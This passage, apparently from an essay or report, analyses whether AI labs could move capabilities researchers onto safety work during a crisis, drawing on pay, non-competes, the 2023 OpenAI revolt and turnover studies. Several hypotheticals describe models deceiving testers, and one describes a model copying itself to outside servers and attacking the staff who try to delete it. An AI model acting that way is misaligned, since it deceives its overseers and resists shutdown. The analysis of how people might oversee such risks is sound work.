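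The same firm reported that Anthropic's pool of researchers grew by about 150% in a year, and that the median researcher had been there for only 0.8 years. Rapid hiring explains most of the short tenure, because a team that grows from 100 to 250 people is 60% new even if nobody leaves. Someone who joined 0.8 years ago on a four-year vesting schedule has received only a fifth of their first grant, so a rival that wanted to hire them would have to replace the other four fifths.

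These figures show that a lab in a crisis could expect to lose a noticeable share of its researchers within a year even if the crisis had no effect on departures. None of them separate capabilities researchers from safety researchers, or show what happens when a lab halts.

### The price of buying out unvested stock

A rival can cancel the financial penalty for quitting by paying the researcher what they would lose, either in cash or in its own shares. Kahn and Goldman report that Google and Meta have offered researchers large stock packages that vest unusually quickly, sometimes turning into cash within months. A new employer can also protect itself with a clawback, which requires the researcher to return part of a signing bonus if they leave early.

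The researcher in the earlier stock example had $6 million of unvested stock and would receive it over three years. Suppose a rival matches that researcher's salary and future grants, and pays cash to replace the lost stock. The smallest payment that would persuade the researcher to move is then:

minimum payment = unvested stock lost + price of conscience − value of returning to capabilities work

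The price of conscience is the extra money a worried researcher would want for doing work they think is dangerous. Assume it is $1 million a year, or $3 million over three years, and zero for a sceptic. Assume also that both would give up $500,000 a year, or $1.5 million in total, to do capabilities work instead of safety work, because it interests them more and brings more prestige. The table is in millions of dollars and uses the falls in share price assumed earlier for a lab that halts while its rivals continue.

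| Situation at the researcher's lab | Unvested stock lost | Minimum payment, sceptical researcher | Minimum payment, worried researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassignment, with no fall in share price | 6.0 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Halt in an internal crisis | 4.2 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| Halt in a disputed crisis | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Halt in an acknowledged crisis | 2.4 | 0.9 | 3.9 |

As Oyer's model of unvested stock predicts, a halt makes the lab's researchers cheaper to hire. In a disputed crisis, a rival could hire three sceptics for the price of one worried researcher, and the sceptics would be keener to start.

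But the worried researcher would probably want more money to ignore the danger if it became widely acknowledged. If the amount were $3 million a year, the minimum payment would rise from $3.9 million to $9.9 million. Others would refuse any sum, probably including people like Daniel Kokotajlo, who was ready to lose most of his family's wealth so that he could criticise OpenAI.

For the most sought-after researchers, however, these differences may be too small to matter. A rival that expects to save $200 million by hiring someone can easily pay $9.9 million. Moderate worries about safety therefore help a lab keep its ordinary researchers, whom rivals value at a few million dollars, more than they help it keep its stars.

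The current employer can also make a counter-offer. According to OODA Loop, Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic won't match Meta's highest offers because that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta hadn't approached. That policy limits how much one outside offer can raise everyone's pay, but it relies on people having other reasons to stay.

### Legal limits on joining a rival

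California, where most American labs have their headquarters, has refused to enforce most non-compete clauses since the nineteenth century. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids contracts that stop people from practising a lawful profession, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024, California law has also voided these clauses when people signed them in other states. A researcher in San Francisco can usually resign from one lab and start work at another the next day.

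Researchers still can't legally take trade secrets to a rival. In 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files before leaving for OpenAI, and a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. A lab can prove that someone copied a file much more easily than it can stop them from using what they remember, such as which methods don't work.

Britain, where DeepMind has its London headquarters, gives employers more power. British courts can enforce a non-compete clause if it goes no further than reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate business interest. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had imposed non-competes of six months on some of its British staff and a year on some senior researchers, and that it was paying some people to stay away from work. Notice periods can further delay a move to a rival. Nando de Freitas, a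 former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that staff contacted him every week to ask how to escape these terms. The British government consulted in late 2025 on whether to restrict or ban non-competes.

If half of what a researcher knows about training models goes out of date in a year, a one-year non-compete halves the value of that knowledge to a rival. In a crisis, DeepMind could therefore reassign its London staff with less fear that they would leave and immediately strengthen a competitor, though its Californian staff could still do so. But non-competes would also stop a worried researcher in London from joining a lab that took the danger more seriously. And because they only restrict where people work next, they can't make a reluctant researcher do good safety work.

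### How a crisis would change the bidding

Rivals have no special reason to raise their offers during a lab's internal crisis, because they don't know about the danger. They may hear that some people at the lab have become unhappy, but the lab's researchers can't explain why without revealing confidential information. A researcher who doubts the danger and has just moved to a secret safety project may look to a rival like an ordinary recruit who wants a change. The rival could then hire someone who knows about a serious danger but can't legally discuss it and is inclined to dismiss it.

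A lab is probably most likely to lose people in a disputed crisis, when it has reassigned its staff and other labs have carried on. Its sceptical researchers have lost the work they prefer, and their shares may have fallen in value. A rival that also thinks the alarm is exaggerated can offer them their old work back, and has more reason than usual to recruit them because each hire might widen its lead. The hiring of Thinking Machines staff in the middle of its fundraising shows that labs will recruit from a competitor when it is vulnerable. Other rivals might bid less because they share the worry or expect governments to intervene.

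OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 is only weak evidence. Metz left for Meta that month, but he had already changed employers in January, so there is little reason to think he left because of the pause. The pause was also short, and people who disliked it could wait for it to end.

If every leading lab halts, a researcher's skill at preventing failed training runs is worth much less, because there are no large runs to save. How much less depends on the length of the halt. A six-month halt would reduce the value of the researcher in the example above only from $200 million over four years to $175 million, so labs might keep bidding to be ready when training resumed. A two-year halt would reduce it to $100 million, and an indefinite one could end the bidding for capabilities skills. Labs might still compete for the same people to do safety work.

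A government ban on large training runs would probably reduce rivals' demand for researchers more than a voluntary halt, since a rival would have to break the law to gain by secretly continuing. Demand would continue wherever the ban did not apply. Chinese labs are also competing for researchers, and ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports annual packages of up to 20 million yuan, or about $2.8 million, for elite specialists. Almost all the moves it describes were within China, and Kahn and Goldman note that Chinese and American labs do not compete for the same pool of people. Most researchers in California would probably not move to China to keep training models, though those with family there might consider it.

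An acknowledged crisis could also leave rivals with less money to spend. 宁明亮Seerning argues that very high pay can last only while technology companies have plenty of cash and can borrow easily. If investors accepted that frontier models were dangerous, share prices would probably fall and loans would become more expensive. Stock would then be less attractive as pay, and rivals would have to make more of each offer in cash when they had less cash to spend.

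### Researchers who choose a lab for its caution

A lab that takes a danger seriously can also attract people. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, left for Anthropic in August 2024, saying that he wanted to focus more on alignment and work with people deeply engaged in the subject. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. According to Axios, top researchers consider whether a company's leaders will use their power responsibly, along with money, computing power and the company's chances of leading the field.

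SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way, and almost 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic's reputation for caution may explain some of this, but so may its rapid growth and the prospect of valuable stock. The labs' different sizes could also matter if the figures only compare the number of people who moved in each direction. If a lab with 2,000 engineers and a lab with 500 each lose 2% of them to the other, 40 people go one way and 10 the other, even though neither lab is more attractive.

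People who join a cautious lab don't necessarily do safety work there. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported that Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May 2026. Not all recruits come for the lab's mission, either. Amodei has warned staff that more and more of them are coming for the money, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). A reputation for caution could therefore help a lab hire many capabilities researchers who would object if it acted on that caution.

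In a disputed crisis, a lab that halted might lose sceptics to its rivals and gain worried researchers from them. The stock example suggests that this exchange would be expensive. At a rival that carries on, the same $6 million of unvested stock falls by only 25%, to $4.5 million. A worried researcher there would accept $3 million less to escape work they think is dangerous, but would want $1.5 million more to give up capabilities work. The lab that halted would therefore have to pay at least $3 million to hire them, while the rival could hire a sceptic from that lab for $1.5 million.

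Moves like these would also change the balance of opinion at each lab. The cautious lab would have fewer people who opposed its halt, which would make the halt easier to maintain. The rival would have more researchers who thought the danger was exaggerated, and fewer colleagues to argue with them. If the rival also had the most capable model, the people best placed to notice a problem might already have left.

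## Whether reassigned researchers would quit

Before managers order a reassignment, they have to guess how many researchers would quit. If they guess too high, they may never give the order, even though nobody has threatened to leave. Jurkovic makes this argument about pauses, and it applies to reassignment too.

Suppose a lab's managers count each researcher who moves to safety work and stays as a gain of 1. They count each one who quits as a loss of 4, because the lab loses a skilled person and a rival may gain one. Reassigning researchers is then a net gain as long as fewer than 20% quit. If the managers reassign 120 people and 10% quit, 108 stay and 12 leave, for a net gain of 60. But managers who expect 25% to quit will predict a net loss of 30 and won't reassign anyone, even if the true figure is 10%.

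Managers also have personal reasons to overestimate how many researchers would quit. The whole company notices when a famous researcher resigns, and the manager who ordered the move may be blamed, but nobody notices an accident that the reassignment prevented. Asking researchers whether they would quit doesn't help much, because those who want to stay on capabilities work can threaten to quit without following through. A manager worried about resignations might then exempt the researchers with the best outside offers, which would leave the strongest researchers on capabilities work.

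### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond to an organisation in decline. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change things by complaining, arguing or organising, which he called voice. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes people put off leaving and often try voice first. Managers learn only that something is wrong when people leave, but they can also learn what it is when people use voice. People who can leave easily have less need to complain, but managers take complaints more seriously from people who could leave.

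Hirschman wrote mainly about customers and members, and an employer has more power over its staff than a shop has over its customers. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three employees OpenAI fired in October 2026 were safety researchers who accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. They also said their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns, and OpenAI responded to that claim in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). If staff do become afraid to speak, managers will hear fewer objections before people resign and will find it harder to predict who might leave.

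Later writers on the workplace added a fourth response, neglect, in which people stay but stop trying. A reassigned researcher who dislikes the new work but wants the rest of their stock to vest has a reason to do this. The lab would count that person as retained but get very little safety research from them.

### The revolt at OpenAI in November 2023

The industry's best-known threat to quit began on November 17, 2023, when the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid". Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, had prepared a report on Altman for other directors. In it he accused Altman of persistent lying and of creating an environment that did not favour the development of safe AGI, according to Piedmont Exedra's (2026) coverage of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The board voted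 4–0 to dismiss Altman. Greg Brockman, whom it had removed as chairman, resigned that day, as did three senior researchers.

Sutskever said in a deposition, reported by CTech, that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. Weekend talks about bringing Altman back failed. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, which Sutskever opposed, but the idea went no further after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. On Sunday night the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive.

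Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. According to court documents described in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told lawyers to prepare a new company for them by Saturday. Nadella testified that he feared a mass departure and did not want recruiters to poach the staff. He also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting their own company or going to Google or Musk's xAI, Courthouse News reported. Microsoft estimated that bringing over Altman's team could cost nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar. Other companies were recruiting too. Salesforce, a business software company, offered to match the full pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, Fortune (2023) reported.

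On Monday, OpenAI's staff circulated a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever also signed, although he was on the board. At that point the board was still willing to test whether employees would leave.

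The staff also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close in early December, and no money had changed hands. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. She also understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter. Some investors considered valuing their OpenAI holdings at zero, apparently to pressure the board, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

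The board gave in and reinstated Altman as chief executive five days after dismissing him. Of the four directors who had voted against him, Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board. Adam D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him. Thrive's purchase of employee shares went ahead. Sutskever testified that he had changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

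### Why the threat worked, and what it says about reassignment

Microsoft's offer meant the staff could leave together and keep the same team, leader and work, whereas someone who resigns alone loses their colleagues and has to look for a job. According to Luciano-Adams, Toner testified that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and that the job offer changed the directors' view of how best to serve the nonprofit's mission.

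Many of the OpenAI employees who signed the letter threatening to quit may not have meant it. A former employee told Business Insider that it "was sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", as quoted in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. Another source said that Altman was not the best chief executive but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". Wccftech, relaying the same reporting, said that most employees did not want to work for Microsoft and that some felt pressure to sign. Once most of the company had signed, the few who refused risked standing out if Altman returned. The 97% who signed is therefore a poor estimate of how many would have left.

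The 2023 crisis at OpenAI showed that a united staff can defeat a board that has the legal power to overrule them, without anyone carrying out the threat to quit. But it is weak evidence about what researchers would do if a lab moved them to safety work. In 2023 the chief executive, most senior managers, the main investors and nearly all the staff wanted the same thing. In a reassignment, the chief executive would probably be giving the order, and many employees would keep their old jobs. A chief executive who wanted the change could also explain it, whereas OpenAI's directors never clearly told staff what Altman had done.

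OpenAI's staff also expected to lose a chance to sell their shares if they accepted the board's decision, whereas researchers who accept reassignment keep their stock. OpenAI has since grown to about 4,500 people. A group that size would find it harder to agree on one demand in a weekend, and might not find a single company willing to hire them all.

The episode may still apply quite directly in one respect. The board gave an unexplained order on a serious matter and met far more resistance than it expected. A lab that reassigns people in an internal crisis without telling them about the danger could also meet more resistance than it expects.

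### What happens when employers move people who didn't ask

Nobody seems to have measured how many researchers quit when their employer moves them to a different kind of research in the same office at the same pay. The closest evidence comes from bigger changes than this.

J. Daniel Kim's *Predictable Exodus* used American census data to follow employees of high-tech start-ups that larger companies bought. These employees had chosen the start-up but not the buyer. In the first year, 33% of them left, compared with 12% of regular hires at the same kind of company. Those who seemed to prefer start-ups were the most likely to leave, which suggests that many left because the new employer did not suit them. The leavers were also more likely to found companies, some of which competed with the buyer. A lab researcher who moves to safety work keeps the same employer, so reassignment would probably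 increase departures by less than the 21 percentage points found here.

Requiring people to move to another city can make many more of them quit. In 2019 the US Department of Agriculture told most of the staff of two research agencies to move from Washington to the Kansas City area or lose their jobs. By the July deadline 145 had agreed and 250, or 63%, had refused or not replied. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, later found that the two agencies' output had fallen for a time. Staff numbers had largely recovered after about two years, but many of the new staff had little experience at the agencies. Many of those who refused had families and homes in Washington, whereas researchers who change projects within a lab don't have to move.

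People who dislike their work often stay anyway. Griffeth, Hom and Gaertner (2000) combined many studies of staff turnover and found a correlation of only about −0.2 between job satisfaction and quitting. Even a stated intention to quit had a correlation of just under 0.4 with leaving, so it accounted for roughly a seventh of the variation. Managers should therefore be cautious about assuming that everyone who complains or threatens to quit will leave.

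Reassigned researchers might also stay but neglect their work. Grissom, Loeb and Nakashima (2014) studied schoolteachers in Miami whom the district had transferred to other schools against their wishes. After the transfer, the teachers took nearly two fewer days off per year, so they do not seem to have stopped trying. However, the district mostly moved them to better schools, and they were still teaching. A pretraining researcher who had to start studying deception in models would face a bigger change.

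### AI teams that companies dissolved or moved

AI companies reorganise often, and some recent cases look like reassignments. But most of those cases moved people away from safety or mission work, the opposite of what a lab would want in a crisis.

The seven members of OpenAI's mission alignment team moved to other teams early in 2026, less than a year and a half after the team was formed. Its head, Josh Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist", Platformer reported. He had left OpenAI by August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). How many of the others stayed isn't publicly known. The team had worked partly on explaining OpenAI's mission to employees and the public, as Data Phoenix describes, so its members' reactions would be a poor guide to how people who train large models would react.

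OpenAI has rearranged its preparedness team's work at least twice. In 2024 it moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to another research role, Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. In July 2026 it spread the team's work across other groups, and the team's latest head, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed to study the implications of self-improving AI. Nobody appears to have lost a job in that change, but The Next Web relays a Financial Times report that repeated reshuffles had frustrated staff. A researcher tired of reshuffles might wait for a move to safety work to end, or look for a more stable employer.

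Google decided to transfer a team of about 90 people who worked on responsible AI from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation in September 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Some people inside the company worried that the team would lose independence and be less able to identify risks in new models. They objected to the effect on the team's work, not to safety work itself. A lab could provoke the same objection during a crisis if it reassigned researchers to safety work without giving them authority over the models they were supposed to make safe.

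In November, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and related work, which is much closer to the kind of reassignment considered here. It is too early to tell how many of them will leave, and any departures will be hard to interpret because many employees can sell large amounts of stock for the first time in the same few months.

### People who quit because there was too little safety work

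Many of the best-known resignations from AI labs, such as Jacob Coxon's, came from people who wanted more safety work. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people at OpenAI who focused on AGI safety were being "increasingly marginalized". He estimated that nearly half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on long-term risks there left within several months. Jan Leike complained that OpenAI put "shiny products" ahead of safety.

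Others left over wider concerns. In February 2026 the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic, writing of "pressures to set aside what matters most", and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put ads in ChatGPT, as Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reported. None of these people resigned because a company had moved them from capabilities to safety work, so their resignations don't show that researchers would refuse such a move. A serious reassignment might even have persuaded some of them to stay.

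Managers who worry about departures should therefore also ask how many people would leave if they did nothing. If a reassignment would drive out 24 sceptical researchers, and carrying on as before would drive out 15 worried ones, the lab would lose only nine more people by reassigning than by doing nothing. Reassignment might still be the worse choice if the sceptics were harder to replace.

### An example with 200 researchers

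Suppose a lab moves 120 of its 200 capabilities researchers to safety work. Suppose also that half of those who quit join a competitor, and the rest start companies in other fields or stop working. The table shows what happens at three quit rates.

| Share of the 120 who quit | Number who quit | Number left on safety work | Number who join a rival | Safety researchers kept per rival hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
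| 5% | 6 | 114 | 3 | 38 |
| 20% | 24 | 96 | 12 | 8 |
| 50% | 60 | 60 | 30 | 2 |

The last column gives a rough test of whether reassigning researchers is worthwhile. If 20% quit, a rival gains one researcher for every eight who stay on safety work. Reassignment then makes the world less safe only if that one researcher does more harm than the eight can prevent. If half quit, the rival gains one for every two who stay, so the researcher only has to do more harm than two people can prevent.

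The quit rate matters much more than where the leavers go. Raising it from 5% to 50% cuts the number of researchers kept for each one who joins a rival from 38 to 2. If all the leavers joined a rival, rather than half, the three ratios would only halve, to 19, 4 and 1.

These numbers give every researcher equal weight, but a few may contribute much more than the rest. Suppose 12 of the 120 each contribute as much as ten of their colleagues. If 24 people quit and none of the 12 are among them, the group loses about 11% of its research capacity. If all 12 are among them, it loses about 58%. A lab therefore can't estimate the damage from the number of departures alone.

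Resignations can also spread, because people follow friends and former managers. If every two resignations lead to one more on average, 12 initial resignations lead to six more, then three, and so on, for a total of 24. Persuading six of the first 12 people to stay would prevent 12 resignations in total.

Some researchers would have left without the reassignment. The retention figures for leading labs suggest that 11% to 20% of new staff leave each year. If 15% of the 120 researchers would have left within a year anyway, that accounts for 18 of the 24 departures in the middle row. The reassignment then caused only six departures, about three of them to a rival. A 5% quit rate over a full year would be lower than normal.

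If a lab kept everyone's pay the same and explained the danger, a total quit rate of 15% to 35% in the first year seems more likely than 5% or 50%. This is a guess based on normal turnover at the labs and on the idea that a new project upsets people less than a new employer does. AI researchers get better outside offers than most of the people in these studies, so the rate could be higher. It could be lower if rivals had halted too, or if the lab had offered paid leave or agreed on alternative roles beforehand.

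### Will resignations matter less as AI does more research?

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work. The exact figure is uncertain because Anthropic based it on ratings from its own models. But if the share keeps rising at a similar rate, managers may soon have less reason to fear resignations.

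In the middle row of the table, 24 of the lab's 200 researchers (12%) quit. Assuming everyone contributed equally and any AI-led research continued as before, the lab would lose 12% of its research if people led all of it, about 9% if AI led 26%, and 2.4% if AI led 80%.

Researchers would then lose power to whoever owns the computing hardware. A lab could make up for a resignation by running more AI agents, and a rival could speed up by buying chips instead of hiring people. A researcher who left would have little to offer without access to a large cluster. Managers could order a reassignment with less fear of resignations, but they could also ignore staff who wanted more caution. The kind of pressure that researchers put on OpenAI in 2026 might not work a few years later.

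There is a good case that AI agents will give some researchers more bargaining power, at least for a while. Agents can run many experiments, but they may still need people to choose the questions and judge the results. Suppose 20 experts could direct as much research as 200 do now. Each would be responsible for 5% of the lab's research instead of 0.5%, so losing one could hold up ten times as much work. Those experts could demand almost anything, even though the workforce as a whole would have less power because most of it would be easy to replace.

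Investors still seem to care about individual researchers. 赵 reports in *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务* that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 4% to 5% after Jeff Dean, one of Google's most admired engineers, left with four other researchers to found a company. Dean's departure explains only part of the fall, because Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in the same reorganisation and Google's next Gemini model was months late. Dean's new company, which plans to automate machine learning research, has investment from Google and an agreement to use Google's cloud computing. This suggests that even a very famous researcher depends on the companies that own the chips.

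A crisis could strengthen the experts' position further if the danger came from the models. A lab that suspected its best model of deceiving people could not safely let that model lead the investigation. It could use older or weaker models for some of the work, but it would need people who understood the suspect model well enough to check the results. Many of those people would be the capabilities researchers who had trained it, so the lab would have to persuade them to stay.

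## What changes when the danger becomes public knowledge

Researchers will be easier to persuade to accept reassignment if they believe the danger is real. In the invented comparison of four options, two researchers had the same pay, standing and interests, and only the one convinced of the danger accepted reassignment. A public warning may convince some sceptics. It may also show researchers who were already worried how many colleagues agree with them, which could change what they do even if they learn nothing new about the models.

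### Mortgage managers and their own homes

House prices in 20 large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Finance companies helped feed the boom through securitisation, which means bundling mortgages and selling investors a share of the repayments. Afterwards, many people suspected that the managers who ran this business had known a crash was coming and carried on for their bonuses.

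In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this suspicion by examining how the managers bought and sold their own homes. Someone who expected prices to collapse soon might still sell a bad mortgage security to earn a bonus, but would be unlikely to buy a second house.

Cheng and colleagues sampled 400 mid-level managers, mostly vice presidents and managing directors, from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006. They used public records to find which homes the managers had bought and sold from 2000 to 2010. They compared the managers with 400 stock analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders, and with 400 lawyers of similar age in the same places who didn't specialise in property. The analysts worked for similar firms to the managers and also earned more during the boom, but had no special knowledge of housing.

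If the managers had foreseen the crash, they should have sold homes before it, or at least avoided buying more. The table shows what each group did in 2005, near the peak.

| Transactions per 100 homeowners in 2005 | Mortgage managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |

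The managers bought more homes and sold fewer than the analysts and lawyers, who knew less about mortgages. The difference in purchases between managers and analysts is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between managers and lawyers is less certain. The gap was largest in Southern California, where the boom was most extreme, though that comparison covers only 52 people. Over the whole period, the managers' timing in buying and selling homes also turned out significantly worse than that of the other two groups.

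Cheng and colleagues could not see whether the managers had bet against house prices in some other way, and they accept that even a careful reader of all the available information might have missed the bubble. They also can't tell why the managers were optimistic. Earning money from rising house prices may have made them optimistic, or the business may have attracted people who already were, just as company stock may attract optimists to a frontier lab.

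Still, the typical manager does not seem to have been secretly afraid. If capabilities researchers are similar, those who dismiss a warning will often be sincere, and a lab that offers them money to overcome their reluctance will have misunderstood the problem.

### How taking a side affects what people believe

An experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), gives more direct evidence that a stake can change beliefs. Pairs of participants read the same documents from a lawsuit over a road accident in Texas. In each pair, one played the injured motorcyclist, who wanted about $100,000, and the other played the driver. Before negotiating, each privately guessed how much a real judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy.

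When participants learned their role before reading the documents, the motorcyclists' guesses averaged about $18,500 higher than the drivers'. When they read the documents first, the gap was only about $7,000, and they failed to settle in 6% of cases, compared with 28% for those who learned their role first.

The participants seem to have interpreted the evidence in their own favour as they read it, even though a wrong guess cost them money. A researcher who has spent two years on a model already has a role when the first worrying test result arrives. The stakes are much larger than in the experiment, which might make the researcher more careful or more biased.

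Researchers' hopes and fears have more room to influence their judgment when the evidence is ambiguous than when it is clear. Suppose two researchers both think there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4. The model then deceives its testers in an artificial exercise. Each researcher updates by multiplying the odds by how much more likely that behaviour is from a dangerous model than from a safe one. A researcher who wants training to continue might say it is twice as likely, and a worried one might say eight times. Both answers are defensible, but the first researcher's estimate rises to 33% and the second's to 67%.

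Now suppose the model instead copies itself to outside servers and attacks the staff who try to delete it. One of the same two researchers might think this is 100 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, and the other 400 times. They still differ by a factor of four, but their estimates of the probability that the model is dangerous are now 96% and 99%. Self-interest can affect how they read both kinds of evidence, but it leads them to different decisions only when the evidence is ambiguous.

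Much of the evidence in a disputed crisis is likely to be ambiguous. After the Hugging Face breakout, people who accepted the same facts disagreed about whether to slow down. A researcher can also dismiss weak signs one at a time. If they judge each sign to be as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one, no number of signs will change their estimate of the danger.

Unlike people in the mortgage business, many people at frontier labs openly say their work is dangerous. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining models there and at OpenAI, he wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Hubinger put the risk at more than 10% over the next decade, though he thought the risk from current models was low, according to The Straits Times'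 *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

Researchers at a lab may therefore accept that AI is dangerous but hold the self-serving belief that their own employer is unusually careful, or that someone else would build the same model anyway. Both beliefs let them keep their jobs with a clear conscience, and both are harder to test than a claim about what a model can do.

### Why people who agree may all stay silent

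Suppose 60 of the 100 researchers on a large training run would privately prefer to stop it. They may all keep working because each thinks few colleagues agree. Each may also think refusing is pointless because the lab would give the work to someone else. That is probably true if one person refuses, but not if all 60 do, because the lab could not quickly find 60 replacements with the same skills.

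These researchers lack common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. If a manager tells each of the 60 about a danger privately, they all know about it, but none of them can be sure that the others do. If the manager announces it in a meeting, they can see one another hearing it. They learn nothing more about the model that way, but they can much more easily ask a colleague what they should do.

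In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much can depend on small differences between people. He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of people who must already be rioting before they will join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 starts to riot, so the person with a threshold of 1 joins. That makes two rioters, enough for the person with a threshold of 2 to join, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

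If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still starts to riot, but nobody is willing to join a lone rioter. The number of rioters falls from 100 to one, even though the two crowds have almost identical opinions.

The same reasoning applies if the 100 people are researchers deciding whether to refuse to continue a training run. Suppose a public warning lowers every threshold above 0 by one in the crowd where only one person acted. Two people are now willing to join the first, their refusal brings in others, and eventually all 100 refuse. Punishment can have the opposite effect. If a dismissal raises every threshold by one in the crowd where everyone acted, nobody is willing to go first. So a small event can have a very large effect on what staff do, or none, and managers can't tell which by counting the people who have already spoken up.

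Thresholds are also hard to estimate by asking people. The economist Timur Kuran used the term preference falsification for misrepresenting one's views in public because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he used the idea to help explain why the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. Each person who hid their discontent made the others feel more alone. Once some people showed it, more felt safe doing the same.

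There is good evidence that correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what others think can change their behaviour. *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), by Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott, reports an experiment with married men in Riyadh. Most of the men privately thought that women should be free to work outside the home, but they underestimated how many other men agreed. The researchers told a random half of them the true figure. Of those men, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest.

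That change was real but modest, and about three in ten is far from the complete cascade in Granovetter's example. It happened because the men had more support than they thought. If a survey at a frontier lab showed that most researchers thought the alarm was exaggerated, worried researchers would have more reason to keep quiet. Sceptics can also use a public dispute to find one another and organise against a halt.

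### A letter that more than 1,100 employees signed

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier," asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down automated AI research. The petition showed AI researchers pressing for more caution. It had 1,134 signatures when it appeared, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later reached 1,171.

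*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), whose signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, by then chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that some way of coordinating might be needed. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally.

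The letter made it easier to say openly that a slowdown might be necessary, because any employee could now cite their own chief executive or chief scientist. But readers could learn little from it about who would stop working on a training run. The signatories asked for the option of slowing down later, and none of them promised to stop or change jobs. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so their employees can't have needed much courage to sign it. A researcher who would refuse to continue a run only if 40 colleagues did the same could read all the names and still not know whether 40 colleagues would refuse.

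Even so, most employees did not sign. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October later said that 394 of the company's employees had signed. That is roughly 9% of its staff of about 4,500, compared with the 97% who signed the 2023 letter to reinstate Sam Altman. Many of OpenAI's employees don't work on models and may have felt the subject was outside their expertise. Others may have disagreed, missed the letter or disliked petitions.

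### The dismissals at OpenAI

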